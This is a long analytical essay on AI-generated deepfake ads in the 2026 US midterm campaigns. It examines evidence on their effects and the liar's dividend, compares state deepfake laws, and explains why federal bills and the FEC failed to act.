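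In Pennsylvania, Stacy Garrity, the Republican challenger for governor, made the AI disclosure part of the joke in an ad featuring a fake Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor. The fake Shapiro says that AI made the ad "thanks to big, beautiful data centers", then says that he fast-tracked the centres after they gave him $5 million in political contributions. A narrator could have made the same accusation without AI, but the ad presents it as a confession in Shapiro's own voice. Shapiro's spokesman called the ad "cheap, dishonest AI bullshit".

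Even reporters can struggle to separate real material from invented material. In Paxton's crayon ad, the fake Talarico reads a new Book of Genesis in which God is nonbinary and creates six genders. Dale Leal writes that the ad quotes remarks Talarico made and puts them in an unbelievable setting, while Rogelberg calls the monologue fabricated. The AI notice appears only after 20 seconds. Talarico could hardly answer such an ad briefly, because he would have to explain which parts he had said, when, and what he had meant.

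Some AI ads don't deceive voters about anyone. Bruce Blakeman's campaign for governor of New York released one in which the Tooth Fairy can no longer afford to pay children under Kathy Hochul. But such ads seem to be in the minority. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) describes AI as "almost exclusively" a tool for attacking opponents.

### Democrats and the White House

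Many Democrats avoided AI ads, but Democratic sponsors paid for 12 percent of the ads in the October count. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, used a largely AI-generated video of himself boxing Donald Trump in his campaign for governor of New Jersey (Caldwell, 2026, *Campaigns Make Use of AI in Attacks*). Andrew Cuomo, New York's former Democratic governor, drew wide criticism for using AI ads against Zohran Mamdani in the 2025 race for mayor of New York City. The Express Tribune (2026) calls Gavin Newsom the most notable Democratic user. Newsom signed laws against election deepfakes as governor of California in 2024, so he has a two-sided stake much like that of the Texas officials.

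Gottheimer's boxing match is obviously fictional, but not all Democratic uses of AI are as harmless. Cuomo aimed his AI ads at a rival, and the crowd in Jasmine Crockett's ad, if it was fake, misled people about her support.

President Trump is the most prominent user. He often posts AI images of himself as a strong and ruthless leader, as Wright describes, and the White House's digital staff publish AI posts that promote him and attack his critics. Axios reports that these posts set the tone for the Republican Party. The National Republican Senatorial Committee, which made the ad with Talarico's tweets, had produced more than half a dozen AI spots by April, including one about Michigan's Democratic Senate candidates in the style of a video game. It also used AI to analyse data and find new small donors.

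A year before the vote, Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) described Republicans as ready to exploit the technology and Democrats, out of power, as mostly reacting to it. The later spending figures bear that out, but they leave out much of what the White House did, because the Wesleyan project counts advertising and a president with a huge following doesn't need to buy ads.

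### What the targets lose, and whether voters are persuaded

The most obvious harm to a target is lost votes, which is also the hardest to demonstrate. *Inside Jon Ossoff's two-year strategy* (Bluestein, 2026) calls Ossoff's win a commanding victory, and Talarico won in Texas. Both men might have won by more without the ads, so their victories don't show that the ads failed. Bluestein attributes Ossoff's win to nearly two years of manoeuvres meant to produce a weaker opponent, and their effect would be difficult to separate from that of any ad.

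Experiments can hold the rest of the campaign constant. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* reports on a Utah Valley University study in which deepfakes were rated at least as credible as real videos and changed opinions just as effectively. This is good evidence that a deepfake can substitute for a real video, but weaker evidence about elections, because a real political video may itself change few votes.

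In a larger set of experiments, reported in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025), Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger showed Americans a made-up political scandal as video, audio or text. Many people believed the video, but no more than believed the other versions. The deepfakes were cruder than those of 2026, so video may now be more convincing than the other formats. Still, the result suggests that some of AI's apparent effect comes from the false story itself.

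The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* gives another reason to doubt direct effects. Voters already receive more political messages than they can absorb, so one more, fake or not, is unlikely to change many minds. The argument is weaker where voters hear little else about a candidate. A deepfake of a well-known senator competes with years of real coverage, but a first-time candidate for the House may have almost none.

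Targets also suffer harms that don't depend on persuasion. Ridout told Rogelberg that answering fakes may take up time candidates would otherwise spend explaining their plans. He also expects that some voters will be influenced by ads they know are AI-generated, and that others will stop believing anything. That loss of trust hurts all candidates who have something true to say, including those whose allies paid for the fakes.

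Sponsors also risk being punished by voters. In an October survey that Greenwood cites, 95 percent of likely voters said it was unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. Even an AI voice imitating the campaign's own candidate was unacceptable to 84 percent. If voters acted on these views, spending $187 million would have been a mistake. Many probably don't notice the AI, or dislike the tactic but vote for their party anyway.

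A 2024 experiment at New York University supports both explanations. Researchers showed people political ads with and without AI labels. One of the researchers, Scott Brennen, told Marketplace (2024) that the labels hurt the candidate who had used AI, but only slightly, in part because many viewers missed them. The lower ratings came from supporters of the candidate's own party and from people judging candidates with no stated party. Supporters of the other party didn't lower their ratings much, perhaps because they already thought poorly of the candidate.

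The experiment took place before most voters had seen many AI ads, and two years of exposure could have made them angrier or more relaxed about them. If the finding still holds, it gives campaigns a selfish reason to leave out the label or print it small. The finding also fits Ridout's account of the party gap. When the backlash comes mainly from a candidate's own supporters, the party with more tolerant supporters loses less support by using AI. Democrats may have avoided deepfakes because they expected to gain less from them, rather than because they had more scruples.

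### Benefiting from fakes without making any

Because convincing AI fakes exist, politicians can now dismiss real recordings and other true evidence as fake. This benefit is called the "liar's dividend." In August 2024, for example, Trump falsely claimed that AI had created the crowd in a photograph of a Kamala Harris rally in Detroit, though thousands of people had been there and many had filmed it.

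In *The Liar's Dividend*, published in the American Political Science Review in 2025, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno used five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether such claims work. Participants read a report of a real scandal involving a politician or watched video of it. They were then randomly assigned to see a made-up statement in which the politician called the story false, an apology, or no reply, and rated their support for the politician. Because of the random assignment, differences in support between the groups should reflect the reply.

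The false denials came in two versions. One raised doubt about the evidence by suggesting that there was too much misinformation around to tell what was true. The other blamed political opponents, inviting supporters to rally round. Both increased support for the politician among members of the politician's own party, members of the other party and independents, and both worked better than apologising or staying silent.

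But the lies worked mainly against written reports and did little to help the politician when participants had watched the scandal on video. The experiments also found no general loss of trust in the media, so the politician gained without convincing people that all news was false.

It is uncertain how well the video result applies in 2026. Voters who have watched a fake Ossoff and a fake Shapiro have more reason to doubt a recording than the participants in those experiments, who had seen few lifelike deepfakes. Nate Persily of Stanford Law School, in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), warns that people may come to dismiss real footage as fake. Barari and colleagues had already found that partisanship strongly influenced whether people accepted *real* videos of politicians as authentic, but not whether they spotted deepfakes. Repeating the Schiff experiments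 with current video and viewers who have lived through the 2026 campaign would test directly whether the result still holds.

Politicians who never use AI can still benefit from the liar's dividend. Even a senator whom deepfakes have hurt can claim that an embarrassing real recording is fake, and the denial becomes more plausible as other people make more fakes. Reliable labelling would reduce this benefit, because if nearly every AI video carried a notice, a recording without one would be harder to dismiss. A politician with something to hide therefore has a reason to prefer weak labelling, even with no plans to make a deepfake.

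### How the stakes differ

A ban in 2026 would have hurt Republicans far more than Democrats. Republican general-election candidates faced few deepfakes because Democrats made few, not because Republicans are less vulnerable to them. That didn't protect Republicans in the primaries, where they ran against each other. Senator John Cornyn posted AI caricatures of Democrats, was depicted in Paxton's fake dance video, and lost the nomination to Paxton in May. A Republican senator worried about the next primary could reasonably want a rule that the party's Senate committee would strongly oppose.

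AI campaign content favored challengers over incumbents less clearly than the theory of incumbent protection would suggest. Cheap attack ads ought to help challengers, and challengers or opposing groups did use AI against the incumbents Ossoff, Hochul and Shapiro. But AI was also used against Talarico and El-Sayed, who were not senators, and several of the most enthusiastic users, including Trump, Abbott and Patrick, already held high office. These are prominent examples chosen by reporters, so they don't show how often each group is attacked.

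Incumbents probably cope better with an attack. Ossoff could condemn the beauty-treatment ads in a national television interview, and Georgia voters had known him for years. Zach Dembo, a Democratic House candidate in Kentucky, faced deepfakes from a group backed by Trump's super PAC. "I did not expect them to lie about my appearance," he told Solender. Voters who had never seen Dembo could have formed their first impression of him from a fake. Incumbents may also gain more from the liar's dividend, because their longer public records contain more real evidence that they could dismiss as fake.

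Outside groups have the simplest stake because they gain from deepfakes but have no candidate's face or voice for a rival to imitate, and no name on the ballot for annoyed voters to reject. They also do much of the spending. Between 8 and 27 September, outside groups accounted for 82.5 percent of ad spending in the Texas Senate race, the Wesleyan Media Project found, while Paxton spent almost nothing on ads. A candidate in that position can promise never to make a deepfake, denounce the other side's, and still benefit from those that friendly groups air.

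## Whom do the state laws protect, and whom do they bind?

Most state laws on campaign deepfakes are older than the 2026 ads. Texas passed the first in June 2019, and California followed in October. Minnesota, Washington and Michigan joined them in 2023. According to the *Tracker*, a bill-by-bill list kept by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, 16 more states passed their first such laws in 2024, seven in 2025 and five in the first half of 2026.

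By July 2026, 31 states had enacted such laws, and courts had blocked those of California and Hawaii, according to *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Public Citizen lists slightly more, partly because it includes Massachusetts, whose law never covered a general election. That law passed two weeks after the 2024 election and expired the following February, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*. Other lists differ because they use other definitions. WashU Law, for example, includes a New Jersey law that makes it a crime to make or spread deepfakes of any kind. Trackers also disagree about which laws are bans. MultiState counts Oregon's as one, while the National Conference of State Legislatures, whose figures appear in Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections*, counts only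 those of Minnesota, Texas and Maryland.

Most of these legislators voted before anyone could know that Republicans would pay for four-fifths of the AI ads in 2026. By Vermeule's reasoning, that ignorance should have made it harder to write a law that favoured one party. But every legislator who voted in 2024 knew that most campaign deepfakes would show politicians like themselves. So if self-interest shaped the early laws, it was more likely an interest shared by incumbents of both parties.

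### The Texas ban

The Texas ban is worded narrowly. Under the Texas Legislature's *Election Code*, a person commits an offence by creating a "deep fake video" and causing its publication "with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result". The definition also requires the video to be "created with the intent to deceive".

Almost every phrase in the ban narrows its reach. It covers only video, so it would not have applied to a fake phone call like the one with Joe Biden's voice, or to Governor Abbott's image of a female Talarico. The prosecutor has to prove two states of mind. The same person must both create the video and cause its publication, which on a literal reading could exclude a campaign that buys a finished deepfake from a consultant. Talarico seems to have noticed this, because his 2025 bill would have extended the offence to anyone who "causes to be created" such a video.

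The 30-day limit mattered in 2026, when Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick released his ad with a fake Vikki Goodwin over the Labor Day weekend, about eight weeks before the vote. The ad came closer to being covered by the ban than most of the year's AI ads, because it was a video and Goodwin was running for state office, but it came out before the 30-day period began. Patrick could also have argued that a brisket tax announced at a football game was satire and deceived nobody.

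The gap for federal races comes from a general clause, which says that the whole title on political funds and campaigns "does not apply to a candidate for an office of the federal government". Public.Law's *Tex. Election Code Section 251.006* shows that the legislature last amended this clause in 1997, so nobody wrote it with deepfakes in mind. When state legislators added the new offence to this title in 2019, it inherited the title's limits. The offence therefore bound candidates for the legislators' own offices but not candidates for Congress. Self-interest seems an unlikely motive for that, although the gap did help state politicians who later ran for federal office, as Ken Paxton did. The clause exempts a "candidate", but its wording less clearly exempts an outside group that attacks one.

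### What legislators said in committee

*States Legislating Against Digital Deception* (Goldberg, 2025) compares the text of state laws with the worries legislators raised in hearings, which the text does not show. Goldberg began with the 14 state laws enacted by the end of April 2024 and, with help from legislative librarians, found 42 hearings on them. The study kept only committee hearings, because courts trust them more than floor debates as evidence of what a legislature meant. This excluded New York and Mississippi. Oregon and New Mexico were also excluded, because their legislatures' websites did not open from outside the United States. The final set was 25 hearings on ten bills, with about seven and a half hours of discussion of the bills themselves.

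Goldberg transcribed the hearings, went through them twice to mark passages in which speakers described a harm, and grouped those passages into four themes. Three of the themes had enough evidence behind them. Legislators worried about election security, candidates' reputations, and the information that reaches voters.

Concerns about election security were mainly about foreign interference. Marc Berman, who sponsored California's 2019 bill, gave three committees nearly the same speech on foreign disinformation. Concerns about reputation focused on the damage from attributing words to politicians that they never spoke. Information was the broadest theme, which included the danger of deception, rights to true information and to know when someone has altered a recording, and a duty on campaigns to be truthful. Berman told a Senate committee that "voters have a right to know" when images do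 not represent reality.

Testimony focused mostly on that last theme, but Goldberg found that the ten enacted laws are "heavily concerned with reputational risks to candidates". They gave candidates rights to sue and often defined the offence by harm to a candidate, while giving voters a patchwork of remedies. None explicitly dealt with foreign interference, despite Berman's speeches about it.

In a few exchanges, legislators talked about their own exposure to manipulated media. Ilana Rubel, the Democratic leader in the Idaho House, said her co-sponsor had been "a victim of artificially manipulated media in his last race". She had made a deepfake of a colleague but did not show it, and she warned that "this could happen to anybody on this committee". In Florida, Representative Alex Rizo said that everyone in the room campaigned at times and that "all of us are susceptible" to AI images used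 for bad purposes.

These remarks are stronger evidence that legislators worried about their own reputations than they may seem. Rubel was trying to win votes, and she evidently thought her colleagues would respond to the idea that they could be next. A legislator who worried mainly about his own reputation would have good reason to talk about voters instead in a public hearing, so we should expect the worry to be more common than such remarks. But a politician who has been the subject of a fake knows something about the problem that others don't, and saying so is not an admission of selfishness.

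Legislators said a great deal about how deepfakes could hurt politicians and almost nothing about how deepfakes protect them. Nobody in the 25 hearings named this protection, known as the liar's dividend, and Goldberg found only two speakers who alluded to it. One was Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, and the other was Bryan Hughes, a Texas senator, who said that deepfakes would make it hard to hold someone accountable for a real misdeed.

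The contrast between testimony and text calls for some caution because it rests on one researcher's judgement of emphasis. Goldberg is inconsistent, describing the laws in one passage as centred on reputations and in a later one as mostly about how people vote, because many of the statutes name both harms. Goldberg also infers a good deal from the rules on who may sue, though there are other reasons for those rules.

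### Who can go to court

| State | Rule | When it applies | Who may ask a court to stop a deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Ban on deceptive video | Within 30 days of an election | Nobody under the ban itself, which only creates a crime |
| Minnesota | Ban on realistic fakes made without consent | Within 90 days before a party's nominating convention, and after absentee voting starts | The person depicted, an injured candidate, the attorney general, county and city attorneys |
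| Washington | Label | No set window | The candidate |
| Utah | Label | No set window | Candidates, the person depicted, citizens, the attorney general, the secretary of state, local prosecutors |

Every state in Goldberg's set that allows civil suits lets candidates bring them. This is the main support for the idea that politicians wrote the laws to protect politicians, but it is weaker than it first appears. The person shown in a fake video is the obvious victim. She knows at once that the footage is false, can prove it most easily, and has a strong motive to sue. A legislature with no stake in the matter would probably also have started by giving her the right to sue. Goldberg offers another innocent explanation, which is that a candidate's right to sue keeps the contest fair. Federal courts already let candidates sue when an opponent breaks election rules.

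Legislators elsewhere could have gone further, as Utah's did by letting voters sue over deepfakes that misled them. In Washington, voters must rely on the candidate to sue. Only Michigan lets organisations sue. If the harm is mostly to voters, as legislators kept saying, Washington's choice is hard to justify on principle. The practical argument for it is that if every citizen could sue, each party's most litigious supporters would take each other to court over jokes.

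In the hearings, committee members asked why candidates couldn't rely on defamation law, and sponsors replied that its standard was too high. To win, a public figure generally has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Courts set that standard to keep politicians from silencing critics with lawsuits. A deepfake law that gives candidates an easier legal route therefore either fills a gap in the law or bypasses that protection for critics, depending on the ad.

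Incumbents and challengers formally have the same right to sue, but suing is expensive. Goldberg points out that candidates in local races can rarely afford it, and that a deepfake could do the most harm in those races, because voters know little about the candidates and there may be no local newspaper left to expose the fake. Goldberg proposes letting district and city attorneys sue as well. This would help poor candidates, who are often challengers. It would also let local officials, many of them elected, decide which candidates to help, and they might be more eager to sue when the candidate is a friend.

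Even a candidate with money may not be able to stop an ad in time. The usual remedy is a preliminary injunction, an early order to stop distribution, which a judge will normally grant only to someone who is likely to win the case. Where the law requires proof of intent, the candidate needs evidence of what the ad's maker intended. But the parties exchange evidence later in a lawsuit, when the election may be over. In the case over the fake Biden calls, the man responsible had publicly admitted his motive, and it still took three months to get a hearing on the injunction. Such delays favour whoever made the ad, though Indiana and Washington tell or encourage their courts to hurry.

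### Windows, intentions and flattering fakes

More than half of the states with these laws apply them only for a set period before an election, according to Ballotpedia. The most common period is 90 days. Kentucky's is 45 days, and California's blocked 2024 law covered the 120 days before an election and, in some cases, the 60 days after it.

A law that applies only in a window before an election protects voters when they are paying attention, and the Supreme Court has said that the public begins to concentrate on elections only in the last weeks. But it doesn't protect a candidate whom voters are just getting to know. The Republican committee released its Talarico video in March, almost eight months before the vote, when even a 90-day law would not have applied. Advertising early requires money early in the race, which incumbents and outside groups tend to have and first-time candidates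 don't. So short windows probably hurt challengers who are attacked more than they help challengers who want to attack. Minnesota's two periods at least cover the nomination contest, when some candidates are least known, but its ban lapses between a party's convention and the start of absentee voting.

Which fakes a state law covers depends on how it defines intent. According to Goldberg, Florida's law requires intent to "injure a candidate", Michigan's requires intent to "harm the reputation or electoral prospects" of one, and Utah's requires intent to "influence voting". Even a law about influencing votes can exempt a fake that flatters its own sponsor if the law has a consent clause. The Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election* punishes only deepfakes made "without the consent of the depicted individual", and a candidate can be expected to consent to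 a flattering video of himself.

This still lets politicians use AI to make themselves look good, an option most of them would like to keep. A senator could publish a fake video of herself wading into a flood to rescue a dog without violating Minnesota's ban. The ban also doesn't clearly cover a crowd of invented supporters, like the one Jasmine Crockett may have used, because it protects people who "did not in fact engage" in the conduct shown, and invented supporters aren't real people. A fake rescue deceives voters as much as a fake insult does. Challengers can use the same gap, so it doesn't entrench incumbents, but it suggests that the law's drafters thought more about harm to candidates than about the harm candidates might do to voters for their own benefit.

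### Labels and penalties

A disclosure law allows an AI-generated attack ad to run as long as it is labeled. The same labeling rule applies to candidates and outside groups, but it probably deters candidates more, because only they can lose their own supporters' votes over it. Some states also require a fair amount of paperwork. In Colorado, the file's metadata must include the disclosure, the name of the tool, and the date and time of creation. A super PAC's video firm can easily add this information, but a volunteer making ads for a school-board candidate may not know how.

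Bans give the depicted person more protection and disadvantage whoever would have made the better deepfakes. Maryland, the latest state to adopt a ban, applies it all year.

Penalties vary widely, and the small ones are hard to defend as deterrents. *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025), from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, described Montana's bill shortly before it passed. The bill set a fine of up to $500 for a first violation. The AI ads in the Wesleyan project's October count cost more than $600,000 each to air, on average, so the fine would add less than a tenth of one percent to the cost of such an ad. Repeat offenders in Montana face prosecution, and a third violation can mean two years in prison. The prospect of prison might deter a consultant, but it arises only after the sponsor has run at least two illegal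 ads, possibly over two elections.

Minnesota, by contrast, added a penalty specifically for candidates, which is the best single piece of evidence against the idea that legislators spare themselves. Its original 2023 law carried up to 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine for an ordinary first offence, and up to five years and $10,000 for a second within five years. In 2024 Senator Erin Maye Quade proposed the additional penalty, as KSTP's *Lawmakers already looking to strengthen new deepfake law* reported. Under her bill, a court that convicts a candidate under the deepfake law must also declare that the candidate "has forfeited the nomination or office", according to the official summary, *S.F. No. 3550* (Stangl, 2024). The legislature adopted the change that May.

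The statute now in force confirms the forfeiture penalty but limits it to candidates for state or local office. It also bars the convicted person from being appointed to the seat afterwards. Federal candidates can still be fined or jailed but keep their seats, because the US Constitution sets the qualifications for Congress. Minnesota's legislators therefore exposed themselves and their challengers to a punishment that members of Congress don't face. Outside groups don't face it either, since they have no office to forfeit. This gives a candidate who wants a deepfake made more reason to leave it to outside supporters, provided that he doesn't arrange it with them.

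These penalties affect a legislator only if somebody prosecutes. Even a severe penalty may deter very few people if it requires a criminal conviction and proof of intent. Still, a legislature that wanted a law that looked impressive but had no effect could have written one without putting its own members' seats at risk.

### Satire, stations and platforms

Most of the state laws leave parody alone, although we might expect incumbents to want protection from ridicule. Some exempt it explicitly, as California's 2019 law and Rhode Island's 2025 bill did. Others, including Minnesota's, cover only fakes "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" them. John Cornyn's "Taxula" would not be covered by that test, but an ad with a lifelike face and an absurd script is a harder case. Idaho has no written exemption. Rubel assured her committee that the bill was no threat to parody, but that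 might not be enough for a satirist who gets a letter from a candidate's lawyer.

A broad exemption helps critics and challengers, but courts would probably have required states to include one anyway, so we can infer little from it about what legislators wanted.

State laws usually exempt broadcasters, platforms and internet providers. Minnesota exempts a station that federal law requires to air a candidate's deepfake. This is fair to the station, which may not censor a candidate's ad, and the candidate remains liable. Michigan's law applies only to those "originally" publishing or distributing the ad, so it doesn't cover people who reshare it. This limit was presumably meant to spare ordinary users, but it would also protect a politician like Spencer Pratt, who let fans make AI videos and then reshared them.

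AB 2655, one of California's 2024 laws, would have required large platforms to block some deceptive election content and label more of it. If a platform failed to comply, candidates, elected officials, election officials and government lawyers could have asked a court to intervene. That list, as Ballotpedia quotes it, did not include voters. Letting sitting officials go to court to have posts taken down comes much closer to a shield for incumbents than anything in Texas or Minnesota. The law was never really tested in practice because a court struck it down for conflicting with federal protections for platforms.

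### Do legislators exempt themselves?

The state laws rarely favor officeholders explicitly. The Texas and Minnesota bans apply to any "person", including a governor, and Goldberg's comparison of ten laws shows no clause that lets an officeholder do what a challenger may not.

The Texas deepfake ban has no exemption for officeholders, though legislators know how to write one. Two sections later, they make it a crime for "a person other than an officeholder" to use the state seal in political advertising. The governor can therefore use the seal in his ads, but a challenger who holds no office can't. The rule has a reason, since a challenger using the seal might look like an incumbent, but legislators still exempted themselves.

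In 2024 an ad falsely depicted Texas legislator Dade Phelan with Nancy Pelosi, according to a Texas Tribune report linked in Election Law Blog's *False ad depicting Dade Phelan with Nancy Pelosi could inspire new anti-deepfake*. His disclosure bill the next year threatened officeholders with the same misdemeanour as candidates and political committees. Phelan openly connected the bill to his own race, telling colleagues that false ads had confused voters so much that some didn't believe Donald Trump had endorsed his opponent, The Texas Tribune reported. Trump had in fact endorsed the opponent, so this confusion would have helped Phelan, if anything.

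The state laws only partly fit the picture of incumbents protecting themselves. They give candidates special rights, but they mostly leave parody legal and bind officeholders like everyone else. Free-speech law explains much of the rest. R Street, which dislikes these laws, treats the time windows, intent requirements and satire exemptions as attempts to narrow them, and thinks a narrow disclosure law would stand a better chance in court than a ban. The features that courts did not ask for show no consistent pattern, since Montana's $500 fine looks lenient and Minnesota's forfeiture looks severe.

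Two gaps in the state laws favour people in office, whether or not anyone intended them. First, many disclosure laws apply to campaign ads and communications, so they may not cover a video from a governor's official press office, which a challenger doesn't have. Second, neither the Texas law nor the Minnesota law penalises a politician who dismisses a genuine recording as fake, and the First Amendment would make such a penalty very difficult to write. The advantage politicians gain from such denials, known as the liar's dividend, probably helps incumbents most.

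## Why have many states passed laws while Congress has not?

State legislators of both parties have voted for deepfake laws, often by wide margins. The Texas ban of 2019 passed unanimously, and only one legislator voted against Minnesota's, according to a speech by Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat (Congressional Record, 2024). Every state law on Public Citizen's list passed with support from both parties. Two of the five states that joined the list in the first half of 2026, Louisiana and Tennessee, have Republican legislatures and governors. Members of Congress are also exposed to deepfake attacks, but they have passed no law specifically on AI political ads.

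Part of the contrast comes from comparing one legislature with 50. By mid-2026, 31 states, or 62 percent, had such laws, so a Congress exactly as likely to act as a typical state would still have had a 38 percent chance of passing nothing. Many of the states also needed several attempts. Bills failed in Kentucky, Rhode Island and South Dakota in 2024 before those states passed laws in 2025, and Maryland's failed two years running before its ban passed in 2026. Congress's failure therefore needs less explanation than it first seems to. But Congress has had bills before it since 2023, and the way they failed helps explain why it has not passed a law.

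### The federal bills

In May 2024 the Senate Rules Committee, which Klobuchar chaired, voted on three of her bills. The first would have banned materially deceptive AI-generated audio, images and video of federal candidates, with exceptions for satire and news reporting, and would have let the candidates sue. The second would have required a notice on political ads substantially generated by AI. The third would only have required a federal agency to write AI guidelines for election officials.

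The ban and the label bill each passed by 9 votes to 2 and the guidelines by 11 to 0, according to Democracy Docket's *Senate Committee Advances Bills Ensuring AI Does Not Impact Security*. The 9–2 counts understate the opposition because they leave out the "no" votes that several absent Republicans, including Mitch McConnell and Ted Cruz, sent by proxy. No Republican on the committee supported the ban or the label bill, according to Truthdig's *Senate Panel Advances Bills to Combat AI in Elections*.

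None of the bills' Republican supporters sat on the Rules Committee. Josh Hawley and Susan Collins co-sponsored the ban, and Lisa Murkowski co-sponsored the label bill. On 31 July, Klobuchar asked the full Senate to pass both by unanimous consent, which skips debate and a recorded vote but which any senator can block. Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the committee's senior Republican, objected to the ban. The label bill failed the same afternoon, according to Issue One, an election reform advocacy group.

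The Senate held no roll call on either bill, so nobody knows how many Republicans would have voted for them. Democrats held the majority and could have tried to force a vote, but that would have taken days of Senate time and the support of at least nine Republicans, since ending debate requires 60 votes. Klobuchar called the situation "a hair-on-fire moment". Her party's leaders agreed with her in speeches but did not set aside the Senate time to force a vote.

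Klobuchar, two other Democrats, and Republicans Hawley and Collins reintroduced the ban in March 2025 as U.S. Congress' *S. 1213* (2025). The Senate referred it to the Rules Committee, which Republicans now control, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* records no action since. All the named sponsors of the 2026 bills are Democrats.

| Bill | Leading sponsors | Main rule | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act (2023, 2025) | Klobuchar, Coons, Bennet (D); Hawley, Collins (R) | Ban on deceptive deepfakes of federal candidates | Cleared committee 9–2 in 2024, failed on the Senate floor; back in committee since 2025 |
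| AI Transparency in Elections Act (2024) | Klobuchar (D); Murkowski (R) | Label | Cleared committee 9–2, failed on the Senate floor |
| AI Ads Act (2024) | Schiff, Kilmer (D); Chavez-DeRemer, Fitzpatrick (R) | Wider ban on impersonating campaigns | Expired with that Congress |
| AI Ads Act (2026) | Schiff, Khanna (D) | Same | Introduced in July |
| FAIR Elections Act (2026) | Merkley and four other Democrats | Ban on false AI election media; limits on removing voters from the rolls | Introduced in June |
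| H.R. 9922 (2026) | Morelle (D) | Label, with civil penalties | Introduced |
| Securing Elections from AI Deception Act (2024, 2026) | Brown (D) | Label; ban on using AI to cheat people out of voting | Expired in January 2025; new version introduced in October 2026 |

Some of these bills had little chance of passing soon. Shontel Brown, an Ohio congresswoman, announced hers on 21 October 2026, 13 days before the election, according to Targeted News Service. Her 2024 version had 46 original co-sponsors and would have had the Federal Trade Commission enforce its rules in federal, state and local elections, according to the Benton Institute's *Rep Shontel Brown Introduces Legislation to Protect Elections from AI Deception*. Any bill that the current Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will expire. Joe Morelle, the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles federal elections,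 seems to have been planning for the next Congress. In Axios' *Democrats eye 2027 crackdown on AI in election ads* (2026), he said that regulating AI in campaigns would "absolutely" be a priority if his party took the House.

Only Democrats have sponsored the FAIR Elections Act, but this may have little to do with deepfakes. The bill would also stop states from removing voters from the rolls based on unverified challenge databases (U.S. Congress, *Fraudulent Artificial Intelligence Regulations (FAIR) Elections Act of 2026*, 2026), and the parties have long fought over the voter rolls. A Republican who disliked deepfakes would have to accept the voter-roll provision to support the bill.

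### The opponents' reasons

Fischer told the Senate that she was also concerned about political deepfakes, but that Klobuchar's ban was "overly broad" and its "vague terms" would "inevitably chill" speech. She also complained that it recycled parts of the For the People Act, a Democratic plan to overhaul voting and campaign finance that Senate Republicans had blocked in 2021. In committee she had argued that states should regulate their own elections and that campaigns could already use state law to get fraudulent ads removed quickly.

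McConnell had a different objection to the label bill. In remarks reprinted in IssueVoter's *Should Congress Ban AI-Generated Misinformation in Federal Campaigns?*, he said that notices on political ads have always told voters who paid for them and have never served "as a content regulation tool". He added that Congress had not settled on a definition of AI. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, called the bills "a solution in search of a problem" in its *Testimony* to the committee. NY1 (2024) reported that Republicans had opposed similar measures for giving regulators too much power.

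At least one ad from 2026 supports the complaint about breadth. Jesse Jackson Jr., a House candidate in Illinois, used AI to strengthen the voice of former congressman Bobby Rush, who had endorsed him. Throat cancer had damaged Rush's vocal cords. An AI notice on the ad could make voters doubt a real endorsement. But Fischer overstated the ban's reach when she said it would prohibit ads made with commonly used editing programs. The ban applied only to materially deceptive content, and the label bill exempted small changes such as colour editing, according to a news report republished by the Office of Senator Amy Klobuchar.

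Her claim about quick removal is also doubtful, given the three-month wait for a hearing over the fake Biden calls. The belief that there was no problem to solve was reasonable in 2024, when campaigns bought almost no AI ads, but not after the 2026 midterms.

These objections were probably sincere, at least in McConnell's case. He had fought campaign-finance regulation for decades and was the lead plaintiff in a 2003 Supreme Court case against the main federal law on the subject. He would very likely have opposed a new rule for political ads whether or not anyone in his party wanted to make deepfakes.

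Free-speech principles alone can't explain why the states acted and Congress did not, because the First Amendment also binds state legislatures. The form of the bills may explain more. CAID's *Deepfakes and the Law*, a University of Denver study of state legislation, calls election deepfake bills "low-friction," meaning that the harm is easy to picture and legislators can vote for one without taking a position on AI regulation in general. In Congress, the proposed ban was an amendment to the Federal Election Campaign Act. Republicans in Idaho or Alabama could vote against fake videos without appearing to endorse the Democrats' views on campaign finance, but Senate Republicans could not do so as easily. Fischer's reference to the For the People Act suggests that she saw the ban as part of the older fight over campaign finance.

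### Two commissions that could have acted

The Federal Election Commission already enforces a ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation", which forbids federal candidates and their staff from pretending to speak for a rival on a matter that damages the rival. In 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen petitioned the commission for a rule confirming that the ban covers deceptive deepfakes. The petition failed in June, when the commissioners split 3–3 on whether to ask for public comments, with the Republicans against. In August the commission agreed to ask for comments on a revised petition. In September 2024 it declined to write a new rule and instead issued an interpretation that the existing ban applies whatever technology a campaign uses.

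In the two-party example, rivals who wanted mutual restraint needed an enforcer that neither side controlled. The commission meets that condition because each party's commissioners have a veto. The veto stops one party from using the commission against the other, but it also lets whichever party prefers the existing rules keep them.

By May 2025 the commission could not have adopted a rule even if its members had agreed. Departures, including President Trump's removal of a Democratic commissioner, had left it with three members, one short of the quorum it needs to make rules or penalise violations. It still had no quorum at the end of that year. Only the president and the Senate can restore the quorum, by filling empty seats.

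The interpretation also left a large gap, because the main part of the ban covers only candidates and the people who work for them, not super PACs. The AI Ads Act is meant to close it. According to *Sen. Schiff, Rep. Khanna Reintroduce Landmark Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), the bill follows recommendations that commissioners of both parties made to Congress. It would extend the ban to everyone, apply it explicitly to AI content, and drop the requirement that the matter be "damaging" to the victim, so a fake but flattering endorsement could also break the law.

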